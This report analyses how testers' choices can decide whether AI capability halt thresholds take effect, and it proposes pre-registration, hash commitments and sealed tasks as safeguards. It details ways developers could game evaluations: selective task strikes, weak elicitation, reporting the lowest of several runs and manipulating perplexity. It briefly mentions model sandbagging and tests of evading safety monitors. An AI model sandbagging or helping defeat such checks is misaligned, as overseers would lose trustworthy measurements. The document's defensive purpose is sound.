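# Pre-registration, separation of duties, random assignment and personal signature as checks on those who test AI against halt thresholds

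## How a tester's choices can decide whether an AI halt takes effect

A halt rule automatically stops the training or release of an AI model once a stated condition holds. The condition is typically a capability trigger, a measured level of ability at which the rule takes effect. For example, a model that can solve half of a set of hard hacking tasks might go no further until its developer has shown adequate safeguards. The appeal is that executives competing with other companies do not have to muster the courage to stop a profitable project, because they agreed to the stopping point earlier, when they had little to lose by agreeing.

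A capability score depends on who measures it far more than a thermometer reading does. The people who write, run and certify the test choose which version of the model to examine, how hard to try to draw out its abilities, which tasks to count and what to do with doubtful answers. This freedom to choose is testing discretion, and whoever has it can sometimes decide, without breaking any rule or lying, whether the halt happens.

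This report examines four checks on testers' discretion. Pre-registration means filing a dated, unalterable test plan before anyone runs the test. Separation of duties assigns the steps of the decision to different bodies. Random assignment picks the evaluator by lot, and personal signature makes a named official accountable for the result. Hardly anyone has studied these checks for AI halts specifically, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, auditing, pollution control and arms control, and it applies to AI halts to varying degrees.

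### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 the developer OpenAI proposed something close to a halt rule. On 22 November its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use a statistic called perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Under the scheme, as described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), labs would agree on capability thresholds, and a lab could pass each one only by showing that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,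 or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model processes a passage in small pieces, called tokens, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The model's loss is the average of −log *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability is set as a minimum perplexity.

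Perplexity is attractive as a halt trigger because it leaves a tester little to decide. The tester runs a fixed text through the model and records a number, without having to write prompts, hand out tools or count attempts. Each lab currently uses its own text and units. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared dataset (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

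Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. First, pretraining loss measures only how well a model has learned to predict a huge body of text. It does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which rewards teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

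In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models improve without a change in perplexity, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held at the leading labs, a perplexity cap could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap had pushed every lab to look for gains elsewhere. The third drawback Kaplan sees, according to 凤凰网, is that this push would lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning, where he thinks there is a greater risk of models drifting from what people intend.

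His second drawback is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could stay clear of the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss figure gets worse while the model gets no weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model trained never to output the letter Z. The model can still be extremely capable, but it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero. Because −log 0 is infinite, a single Z makes the perplexity infinite and puts the model infinitely far from the trigger. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues suppose that subtler ones exist. Auditors would have to catch those by reading training code and data, or by giving the model extra training to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

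Larsen and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which a company changes how it cuts text into tokens, or trains its model to predict several tokens at once, and the perplexity worsens as a result. The company may have had good engineering reasons, so someone would have to decide whether this was gaming, and Pachocki's essay doesn't specify who. They still support the proposal because people would probably notice egregious gaming and could amend the standard. That seems fair for a first standard among labs that broadly mean well, but it is less reassuring when the rule must bind a lab that doesn't want to stop.

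Kaplan suggests tracking other measures alongside the loss. Faisal lists them: a capability score after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the labs to verify the numbers. These are much closer to what a halt rule is meant to catch. But they also require someone to test what a model can do on a set of tasks, which introduces all the choices that measuring perplexity avoids.

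### One test, from model to certificate

A simple halt rule might stop training if a model solves at least 50% of 200 test tasks. The test's designer draws the tasks from a larger sealed pool, which is kept secret until the run so that nobody can train a model on it. An evaluator runs the test, and a certifier officially declares whether the model has reached the threshold. In this example, the model solves 102 tasks, or 51%.

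The result can depend on which model the tester chooses. A developer usually has several: snapshots from different weeks of training, a version that refuses dangerous requests and an earlier one that does not, and often a system used inside the company that is stronger than any on sale. Faisal notes that the lowest point on Anthropic's published loss curve belongs to the company's most capable internally deployed system, not to a released product. A tester who evaluates only released products would miss it. Refusals also affect the result. A model that declines 30 hacking tasks is recorded as failing them, even though a thief who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away.

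Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. Of the choices on the list, this one probably affects scores the most. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that with a simple set-up the model completed 62.3% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. The figure rose to 70.3% when Anthropic let the model make many attempts in parallel, threw out those that broke existing tests and had a second model pick the best of the rest. In July 2025 xAI reported that its Grok 4 correctly answered about 25% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, without tools, about 39% with a programming tool and web search, and about 44% when several copies worked on each question together.

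The computing budget alone can also decide whether a halt takes effect. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 at different settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. o3 solved 41% of the puzzles at the low setting and 53% at the medium setting. If a halt had been set at 50%, the choice between these settings would have decided whether it took effect. Newer models have since overtaken the three models discussed here, and the gap between settings surely differs across models and tests. But these were ordinary, openly described settings, chosen by people who had no halt to avoid. A tester who deliberately used weak elicitation to get a low score could have done so just by keeping the default settings.

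The evaluator decides what counts as a proper run. A long task may be interrupted because a server drops out, a tool fails to load or the model hits a time limit with the work nearly done. The evaluator can then count the task as a failure, run it again or leave it out. ARC Prize faced this problem with o3 at its highest setting, where the model returned no answer so often that the foundation kept the result off its leaderboard. Reruns are harmless if the evaluator applies the same rule whether the interrupted attempt was going well or badly.

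*Which tasks to strike out?* Every large test contains some bad tasks, and a careful evaluator removes them. Suppose that after the run the evaluator finds 10 of the 200 faulty, and the model had solved 8 of those 10. That leaves 94 solved out of 190, which is 49.5%, and training goes on. The same number of strikes can give quite different results:

| Tasks struck | Solved among them | New score | Halt at 50%? |
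|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 102 of 200 (51.0%) | yes |
| 10 | 8 | 94 of 190 (49.5%) | no |
| 10 | 7 | 95 of 190 (50.0%) | depends on the wording |
| 10 | 5 | 97 of 190 (51.1%) | yes |
| 10 | 0 | 102 of 190 (53.7%) | yes |

If the evaluator strikes *m* tasks, *s* of which the model had solved, the score becomes (102 − *s*)/(200 − *m*). The score falls below one half exactly when the struck tasks include at least five more solved than unsolved ones, so striking five solved tasks is enough.

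An honest evaluator could strike out 8 solved tasks and only 2 unsolved ones. If faults fell at random, a batch of ten faulty tasks would contain 8 or more solved ones about 6% of the time, so this split is unusual but doesn't prove dishonesty. In practice, the type of fault affects whether the model solves the task. The model will tend to "solve" a task if the answer has leaked onto the internet or the automatic marker accepts nonsense, and to fail one if the answer key is wrong or the instructions are impossible to follow. An evaluator who rereads only the successes will find mostly tasks that were leaked or marked too leniently, and striking them out will lower the score. Rereading only the failures will raise it. The choice of which tasks to reread can therefore decide the outcome even when every strike is correct.

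Anthropic's SWE-bench results are a small, real example of how leaving out tasks can change a score. The 70.3% result covered only 489 of the 500 tasks, because 11 would not run on the company's systems. The simple set-up scored 63.7% on those 489 tasks and 62.3% on all 500. Anthropic disclosed the omission and gave both numbers, and there is no reason to doubt its explanation. Still, the 1.4-point difference is larger than the one point by which the model in the example crosses its trigger.

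*What is a solution?* Suppose the model gets five attempts at a task and has a 20% chance of succeeding on each. If the score is its average success rate, the task adds 0.2 points on average. If one success in five is enough, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the model must succeed in most of its attempts, the chance is about 6%. Each rule can be justified, so the choice should depend on the danger that the halt rule is meant to prevent. Counting a single success makes sense if one is enough to cause harm, as when a burglar opens a lock, while requiring a majority makes sense if the harm depends on the model working reliably. Markers also have to decide whether partial solutions count, and whether a model that found a loophole in the task has solved it or cheated.

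Whether a halt takes effect can depend on how much certainty the rule requires. The 200 tasks are a sample from a larger pool, so the model's 51% score is an estimate of its score on the whole pool. The standard error is √(0.51 × 0.49/200), about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 44% to 58%. The same model could easily have scored 49% on another 200 tasks from the pool. A score of 51% triggers the halt if the rule uses the score alone, but if the rule requires the entire range to lie above 50%, even a score of 56% would not trigger it.

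*What does the certifier declare?* The certifier has to turn the score into a yes or a no, and may be free to ask for a retest, wait for a dispute over faulty tasks to finish, or attach conditions. Rounding can also matter. A score of 94 out of 190 is 49.47%, but rounding it to 49.5% and then to a whole number gives 50%, which puts the halt back into effect.

Developers are most likely to push scores down to stay below the threshold, since a halt may cost them a great deal of money. Constantin quotes OpenAI's claim that a pause in training and testing in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". But a competitor, or a rival state with a seat on the testing body, could gain from a halt and use the same methods to push scores up. If a model solves 98 of 200 tasks, it scores 49%; removing 10 tasks of which it solved only 2 raises the score to 96 of 190, or 50.5%. Developers do not always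 want low scores either, because a score that a company would like to be low in a halt test is often one it would like to be high in a product launch. A check that guards only against low scores would help anyone who wants a high one.

### Remove, expose or relocate

A safeguard can remove, expose or relocate a choice such as striking those 10 tasks. A rule that forbids all strikes removes the choice, and the faulty tasks stay in. A rule that makes the evaluator publish the list of struck tasks and the reasons exposes the choice, but the evaluator still decides. A safeguard relocates the choice when it moves the decision to another person or stage. For example, if nobody may strike a task after the run, whoever reviews the pool before the run decides which tasks are sound, and that reviewer may have just as much at stake in the result and be much harder to monitor.

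Criminal lawyers had this argument in the 1970s, when American judges had wide freedom in sentencing and reformers wanted to replace much of it with fixed or presumptive terms for each offence. Albert Alschuler, in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power* (1978), warned that this would concentrate power in prosecutors' offices. Prosecutors in the United States choose the charge and bargain over it, mostly in private, so if the offence fixed the sentence, they would in effect choose the sentence too. Scholars came to call this idea the hydraulic displacement of discretion, meaning that reducing discretion in one place increases it by the same amount in another.

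Minnesota's sentencing guidelines, introduced in May 1980, allowed a test of the hydraulic account. They used a grid that set a presumptive sentence based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record, and a judge who departed from it had to give written reasons. Prosecutors faced no comparable limit on what they charged. If the hydraulic account were right, prosecutors should have taken up the discretion that judges had lost, and the unequal treatment that the grid was meant to remove from sentencing should have reappeared in charging. Terance Miethe, in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* (1987), compared how prosecutors charged and bargained before and after the change and found little support for this account. In particular, defendants' social background did not become a markedly stronger predictor of how prosecutors treated them.

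Displacement is therefore a hypothesis to check in each case. The strong version, in which every choice taken from one official passes intact to the next, fared poorly in the place Miethe studied. There is better support for a weaker version, in which an upstream choice can matter a great deal when the law ties the outcome to it. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr, in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), followed federal cases from arrest to sentence and found that Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of that gap, especially charges that carried mandatory minimum sentences. The study does not compare the years before and after a reform, so it cannot show that discretion moved from judges to prosecutors.

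Neither study applies directly to AI. Minnesota's prosecutors handled thousands of mostly routine cases, and few probably cared much about defeating the grid itself. A developer facing a halt cares about one result, perhaps more than about anything else that year, and has skilled staff to look for any choice that remains open. Relocation of discretion is therefore likelier than it was in Minnesota. It is also harder to detect. Miethe could see whether charging had shifted because he had many cases from before and after the reform, while a halt rule might produce only a handful of tests a year, each on a different model and few of them close to the line. When a model solves 102 tasks out of 200, a reviewer has no earlier and later cases to compare, only the ten strikes and any record of who proposed them and when.

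## Publishing the test protocol and analysis plan in advance

An evaluator who removes ten tasks after seeing the results may be correcting errors or manipulating the score, and an outsider can rarely tell which. Pre-registration makes it easier to tell, because outsiders can compare what the evaluator did with the registered plan. The analysis plan is the part of that plan that covers scoring, exclusions, statistics and the decision rule.

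The practice comes from medicine and psychology. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, as Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Psychologists took up registration later, during a crisis of confidence in their published findings. In 2015 a large project repeated a set of published experiments and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Much of the trouble came from researchers making ordinary choices, such as which data to exclude and when to stop collecting, after looking at their results. Registration was meant to stop this, though researchers in both fields have often departed from their plans.

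### One run or the lowest of five

The gain is easiest to see with a model close to the trigger. Suppose the model in the earlier example would solve 52% of all the tasks in the sealed pool, so a perfect test would halt it. On 200 tasks drawn fresh from the pool, it will solve 104 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 7. About 26% of the time, it will score below 50% by solving 99 or fewer.

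An evaluator who wants to avoid the halt can run the test five times with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score. The chance that all five runs reach 50% is 0.74⁵, or about 22%, so the evaluator gets at least one score below 50% about 78% of the time, and that score would be genuine. An evaluator who wants a halt can run the test five times on a model whose true rate is 48% and report only the highest score.

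| What the evaluator reports | True rate 52%: chance of escaping the halt | True rate 48%: chance of a needless halt |
|---|---|---|
| One run, fixed in advance | 26% | 31% |
| The most convenient of five runs | 78% | 84% |
| All five runs pooled (1,000 tasks) | 10% | 11% |

If the evaluator registers a single run in advance, they can't choose among five, and the risk of a wrongful escape returns to 26%. The remaining risk comes from the sampling error of a 200-task test, which registration can't reduce. But the evaluator could make better use of the same computing budget by registering all five runs and pooling them. These figures assume that each run uses fresh tasks. Five runs on the same 200 tasks would give more similar scores, so picking the lowest would make less difference.

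An evaluator could also change the set-up between runs. Vaccaro shows how much that can matter in a different kind of test, one for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She put five estimation questions to nine language models, varying the role they were told to play, how distant the irrelevant number was, how it was presented and how outliers were treated. That made 2,430 combinations, each of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen and reported. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from strongly negative to above 1. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have concluded that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or do the reverse.

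We can't tell from the simulation how far a capability score would move. Some of the spread reflects real differences between the nine models, whereas a halt test concerns only one. Still, the simulation shows that defensible set-ups can support opposite conclusions, and a reader who sees only one set-up can't know this.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues argue that registration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions, and that it is of little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because nothing else discourages repeated attempts. A long hacking test costs far more than a dollar, but a developer with a halt at stake can afford to run it many times.

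### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a template for registering experiments on AI agents, and most of it carries over to a halt test. The researcher gives the exact version of the model, copies out every prompt in full, and sets limits on tokens, time and retries. Full prompts matter because small changes in wording or layout can change a model's answers. The template also asks for a rule on malformed answers and refusals. If another AI model marks the answers, the researcher specifies its version and the prompt it works from. A plan for the test in the example might contain the following:

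| Choice | Possible entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | The snapshot saved on a stated date, before any training to refuse requests |
| Prompts and tools | The full text of every prompt; a command line but no internet access |
| Attempts | Five per task, with one success enough |
| Budget | A token limit and a time limit for each attempt |
| Interrupted attempts | Rerun with the same settings, however well the attempt was going |
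| Faulty tasks | No strikes after the run |
| Marking | A named marking program, with its version |
| Decision rule | Halt if the unrounded score is at least 50% |
| Number of runs | One, on 200 tasks drawn by lot from the sealed pool |

The entry on faulty tasks is the hardest to get right, because nobody can foresee every fault. A plan could let a reviewer remove faulty tasks without knowing which ones the model solved, so that the reviewer can't steer the result. But some faults are visible only in the record of the model's work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of government AI institutes, warns that models sometimes search for the answers online, disable a failing check or find a solution file left in the test environment. Reviewers have to read the record to catch these cases, and the plan can at least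 require them to read failed attempts as carefully as successful ones.

Any single set-up is somewhat arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can register a range of set-ups and a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case. In a halt test the worst case would be the highest score, so an evaluator would gain nothing by including a weak set-up. But the highest of several scores is partly luck. As the table of five runs shows, a model that belongs just below the threshold would often score above it, so whoever writes the plan would have to allow for this when setting the trigger.

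Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, place registration within a complete procedure for testing AI. It has six phases:

1. The evaluator defines the purpose of the test and what would count as success.
2. The evaluator chooses the methods and decides how to analyse the data.
3. The evaluator writes a project plan, circulates it for comment and registers it.
4. The evaluator runs pilots, then collects the full data.
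5. The evaluator explores the data and carries out the planned analysis.
6. The evaluator draws conclusions and files a final report that explains every deviation.

Two of the steps after registration reopen choices. The evaluator adjusts the protocol if the pilots in phase 4 reveal problems, and may change the analysis plan after first looking at the data in phase 5. Carro and colleagues consider deviations completely acceptable as long as the evaluator explains them clearly. This makes sense for a small company choosing a customer-service bot, the sort of user they mainly have in mind. In a halt test, however, the first look at the data is when an evaluator would notice that removing eight solved tasks and two unsolved ones brings the model's score below 50%. A halt test therefore needs a stricter procedure, in which the evaluator may explore the data freely but must calculate the trigger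 score exactly as registered. PREP-Eval also doesn't specify how to turn results into a deployment decision, so the halt rule would have to specify that.

Pilots are difficult to forbid, because an evaluator who has never tried a set-up on the model will probably fail to draw out its full ability. Vaccaro would instead require researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the early results influenced the plan. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about the other fourteen. Researchers can also register a rule for responding to the pilot, for example that they will switch to harder tasks if the model gets more than 90% right. They also attest that they have not yet begun to collect the real data. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about all this, but thinks a written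 record makes lying riskier, especially if the researcher must also share the raw outputs.

The International Network recommends a safeguard that depends less on evaluators' honesty. Evaluators divide the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning the set-up, and 20–30% that they do not look at until the final test. The Network calls tuning on the final tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

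The split between tuning tasks and final tasks protects against scores that are low by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries five equally good set-ups on the tuning tasks and registers the one with the lowest score. Because the set-ups are equally good, the registered one has the same 26% chance as the other four of falling below the line on fresh tasks. The split does not protect against a set-up that really is weak. If the time limit is too short for the model to finish its work, the score will be low on both the tuning tasks and the final ones.

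### Custody, dates and deviations

Researchers usually register a plan by uploading it to a public site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records the date. They can keep the plan private until they choose to release it. Carro and colleagues allow either a public plan or a private one that selected outsiders can see, and leave the choice of registry for later. They prefer public registration where possible because it discourages people from running a test first and registering it afterwards. If outsiders can demand even small changes to the plan, an evaluator who has already run the test in secret will have to run it again.

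*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) would give the keeper of the plan much more power. Its Discovery Certification Protocol checks claims that an AI research agent found something useful through its own experiments. Before the run, the claimant registers the model, tools, budget, stopping rule and analysis. An independent authority approves the plan, holds the sealed test and secures the records so that later tampering would show. The claimant must settle on a final result before anyone reveals its score.

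Every audit the claimant starts also counts against a fixed allowance for error, even if the claimant abandons the audit. For example, if a total allowance of 5% is split equally among five audits, each may carry only a 1% risk of a wrong verdict. Together, the five audits are then no riskier than a single audit at 5%, and abandoning one that is going badly does not restore its share of the allowance. The claimant also fixes the number of attempts, because this determines how much a series of failures proves. In two of the trials, 96 fresh agents tried to match a result without access to the original agent's experiments, and all failed. At 99% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.7%.

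This is the most direct answer to the five-run trick, but it has been tried only under favorable conditions. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates. Their protocol also relies partly on the model provider's records to reveal runs that a claimant left out. In a halt test, the provider is often the developer, which may have the most to hide. An outside authority would therefore need its own access to the developer's computing logs.

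Something goes wrong in almost every long test, so the plan also needs a procedure for deviations. PREP-Eval has the evaluator report them at the end, when they already know the score and can choose an explanation to suit it. A log written during the run is better evidence. The International Network asks evaluators to note what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. If the registry dates each entry on arrival, a reviewer can see whether the evaluator made a change before or after learning the score.

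The evaluator can also report the score with and without the change to the plan, as Anthropic did for SWE-bench. The halt rule has to state in advance which score counts if the two fall on opposite sides of the trigger. The score under the original plan seems the better default, because otherwise every mishap would give the evaluator a chance to reopen the decision.

### Public plans and secret tasks

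Publishing the full plan would ruin the test, because a developer could train its model to solve the published tasks or, to avoid a halt, to fail them. Some tasks would also be dangerous to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in biosecurity even the questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely.

A sealed test set reduces both risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began operating one in July 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a sequestered environment where models work on data their developers have not seen. According to Defense One (2026), the first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and taking part is voluntary. No halt depends on the results, so developers have less reason to try to see the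 test data beforehand.

If the tasks are secret, the designer could replace some of them after the run without anyone noticing. A hash commitment prevents this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even a comma produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. The designer puts the tasks and any secret parts of the plan into a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash before the run. After the run, the designer gives the file to a reviewer, who recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the file has not changed.

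The random number stops outsiders from guessing the hashed text. If the only secret were whether the trigger was 40%, 50% or 60%, anyone could otherwise hash all three versions and see which one matched. The designer can also hash each task separately, then show a reviewer ten disputed tasks and keep the other 190 sealed for another test. Developers can publish a hash of a model's weights in advance, and the evaluator can check it against the weights on the test machine to confirm that they are the registered snapshot.

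A hash shows that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since. The plan in the file may still contain bad tasks and an absurdly short time limit, and someone may have run the test before registering it. The hash also doesn't reveal how many other plans exist. An evaluator could publish five hashes for five plans, run all five tests, and open only the plan with the lowest score. Nobody else could work out the other four plans from their hashes, and the chance of escaping the halt would be back at 78%.

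Only the registry can close this gap. It could accept one plan for each model and trigger, number every plan it receives, and require the evaluator to disclose them all. Existing registries take milder steps. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes plans public after an embargo (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*).

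Sealed tasks also become less secure with use. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer gets a copy of every task the model attempts. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive passages that a model is unlikely to reproduce unless it has trained on them. A canary can show that a developer trained on the tasks, but probably not that an engineer read them and wrote similar ones.

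### Registering before the model exists

When a model is already available, an evaluator can test it as often as they like and then register whatever worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose registering the plan before the model exists, to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. Many researchers use language models to label data, and can reword the prompt until the labels support their theory. Under the proposed protocol, the researcher perfects the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

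Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, a model classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. They treated all the reviews as human-written because language models were not yet widely available. In the other, a model compared food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days to judge which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models from four companies. A set-up counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day to be lower in calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

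They then checked whether each successful manipulation also worked on the next model. The manipulations failed in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) in the review task and in 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. On 25 March 2026 they registered their own study, and six days later xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Registering the set-up that had worked best on the latest model, or most often so far, helped only a little. With either strategy, at least 60% of the manipulations still failed.

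These samples are small, and the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 53.5% to 87.5%. The thresholds are also low. On 100 pairs of diaries, a shift of three percentage points is well within chance variation, and about a quarter of the usable combinations of model and set-up in that task crossed the threshold. A set-up picked at random would therefore have failed on the next model about three times in four, roughly as often as one that had just succeeded. This is good for the protocol, because knowing what worked last time was of little use. But it also suggests that many of these manipulations succeeded by chance, which would explain why they didn't work on the next model.

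A developer trying to avoid a halt can lower scores with methods that carry over from one model to the next, such as setting a short time limit or leaving out a tool. Publishing the protocol in advance is therefore likely to work well against picking the luckiest of many runs, but poorly against weak elicitation.

The timing is also awkward for a halt. The model may already exist, and its developer may have worked with it for weeks. Waiting for the next model would leave this one untested, and the next one will probably be more capable. In the study, a researcher would have waited a median of 10.3 days for a release from any of four companies, but a single developer's next model could take months.

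Pre-registration is better suited to a halt rule that applies during training. The evaluator can register the plan before training begins and specify when the developer must save a snapshot for testing, for example after a certain amount of computing, so nobody can test that snapshot before the plan is registered. The developer can still test a snapshot from the day before the specified one, which will behave almost identically, so this makes cheating harder mainly for outsiders.

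One of the study's rules would be dangerous in a halt test. If more than half of a model's answers were unusable, Thomas and colleagues discarded them and went on to the next model. This rule removed Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview completely from both tasks. The rule is reasonable for researchers who only need a working instrument, but in a halt test it would let a model avoid a halt by giving unusable answers. The plan should instead require the evaluator to fix the problem and repeat the test.

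### How many evaluators register their tests

Few AI evaluators seem to register their plans. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The database field for a link to a registered plan was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks. Some evaluators may have registered plans that the database misses, because it draws on published material, and Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. Carro and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute uses pre-registration in its own evaluations.

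For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record also lacks at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test. In tests of AI agents, which are the closest to the hacking test in the example, every result lacks an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Where developers and outsiders had both published results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers 0.0%. A reviewer can't detect a deviation from the plan without knowing what the evaluator did, so a halt rule would have to require records that developers do not now publish.

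The International Network's glossary describes pre-registration as best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work begins on the model. That definition doesn't require anyone to publish the plan or lodge it with an outsider. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide released in January 2026 that covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network credits the draft with three principles for test design, which are to make results comparable between models, make conditions resemble real use, and keep costs under control. The guide is voluntary and aims to make results valid, transparent and repeatable, which would help an honest evaluator more than it would restrain a dishonest one.

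Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors of AI companies to register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results. They also want auditors to be free to change an audit's scope partway through, because important problems may emerge only during the work. These two aims can conflict in a halt test. For example, an auditor following a registered plan might notice signs of sandbagging (the model deliberately performing below its ability) when the plan makes no provision for it.

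An auditor who finds something outside the registered analysis should be able to pursue it without rewriting the test. One solution is to let the registered score alone decide whether the halt rule takes effect. Any other finding could lead to a second registered test, with training suspended in the meantime. This gives the auditor some discretion, which someone who wants a halt could abuse. But the auditor would have to order the second test openly and give reasons, which is better than quietly changing the analysis.

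### The choices left to the plan's author

Registration removes choices that an evaluator would otherwise make after seeing the results. Whoever writes the plan still makes those choices beforehand, and can often predict their effect. In ARC Prize's test of o3, for example, a plan that specified the low reasoning setting would have kept the score below a 50% trigger and prevented a halt. The evaluator could have followed that plan exactly, and its hash would have matched the registered one.

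How much the plan's author already knows about the model therefore matters. A developer who has used it internally for a month will have a good idea which settings will produce a low score, while an outsider who has never used it can only guess. Even if an outsider writes the plan, the developer may offer advice about prompts and time limits that the outsider may have no way to check. Vaccaro's disclosure of pilot runs would help if it covered the developer's tests of the model as well as the author's.

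Vague wording leaves some choices to the evaluator. If a plan allows "reasonable" exclusions, the evaluator decides after the run what is reasonable and can cite the plan to justify it. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria precise enough for a third party to apply them to any new model. The same standard could apply to every entry in a halt plan, so that two people working independently from the plan and the raw records should arrive at the same score.

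Publishing the plan early makes the author's choices easier to challenge. Critics can object that a time limit is too short before anyone has a score, when it is harder to dismiss them as wanting a particular result. They can't examine sealed tasks, so somebody they trust has to do it for them. Their objections will change the test only if someone other than the author has the power to send the plan back.

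## How far published plans have bound researchers and drug companies

Publishing a plan restrains an evaluator only if they follow it, or if somebody notices when they don't and can act on it. Medical researchers have registered their trials for about 25 years, and psychologists and economists for a little over ten, which is long enough for others to check what difference it made. Their experience applies only partly to AI halts, because a developer that escapes a halt may save a product worth billions of dollars, while a psychologist who strays from a plan may gain a publication. Drug companies are a closer match, because they also pay for tests that decide whether they can sell a product.

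### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial is designed to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

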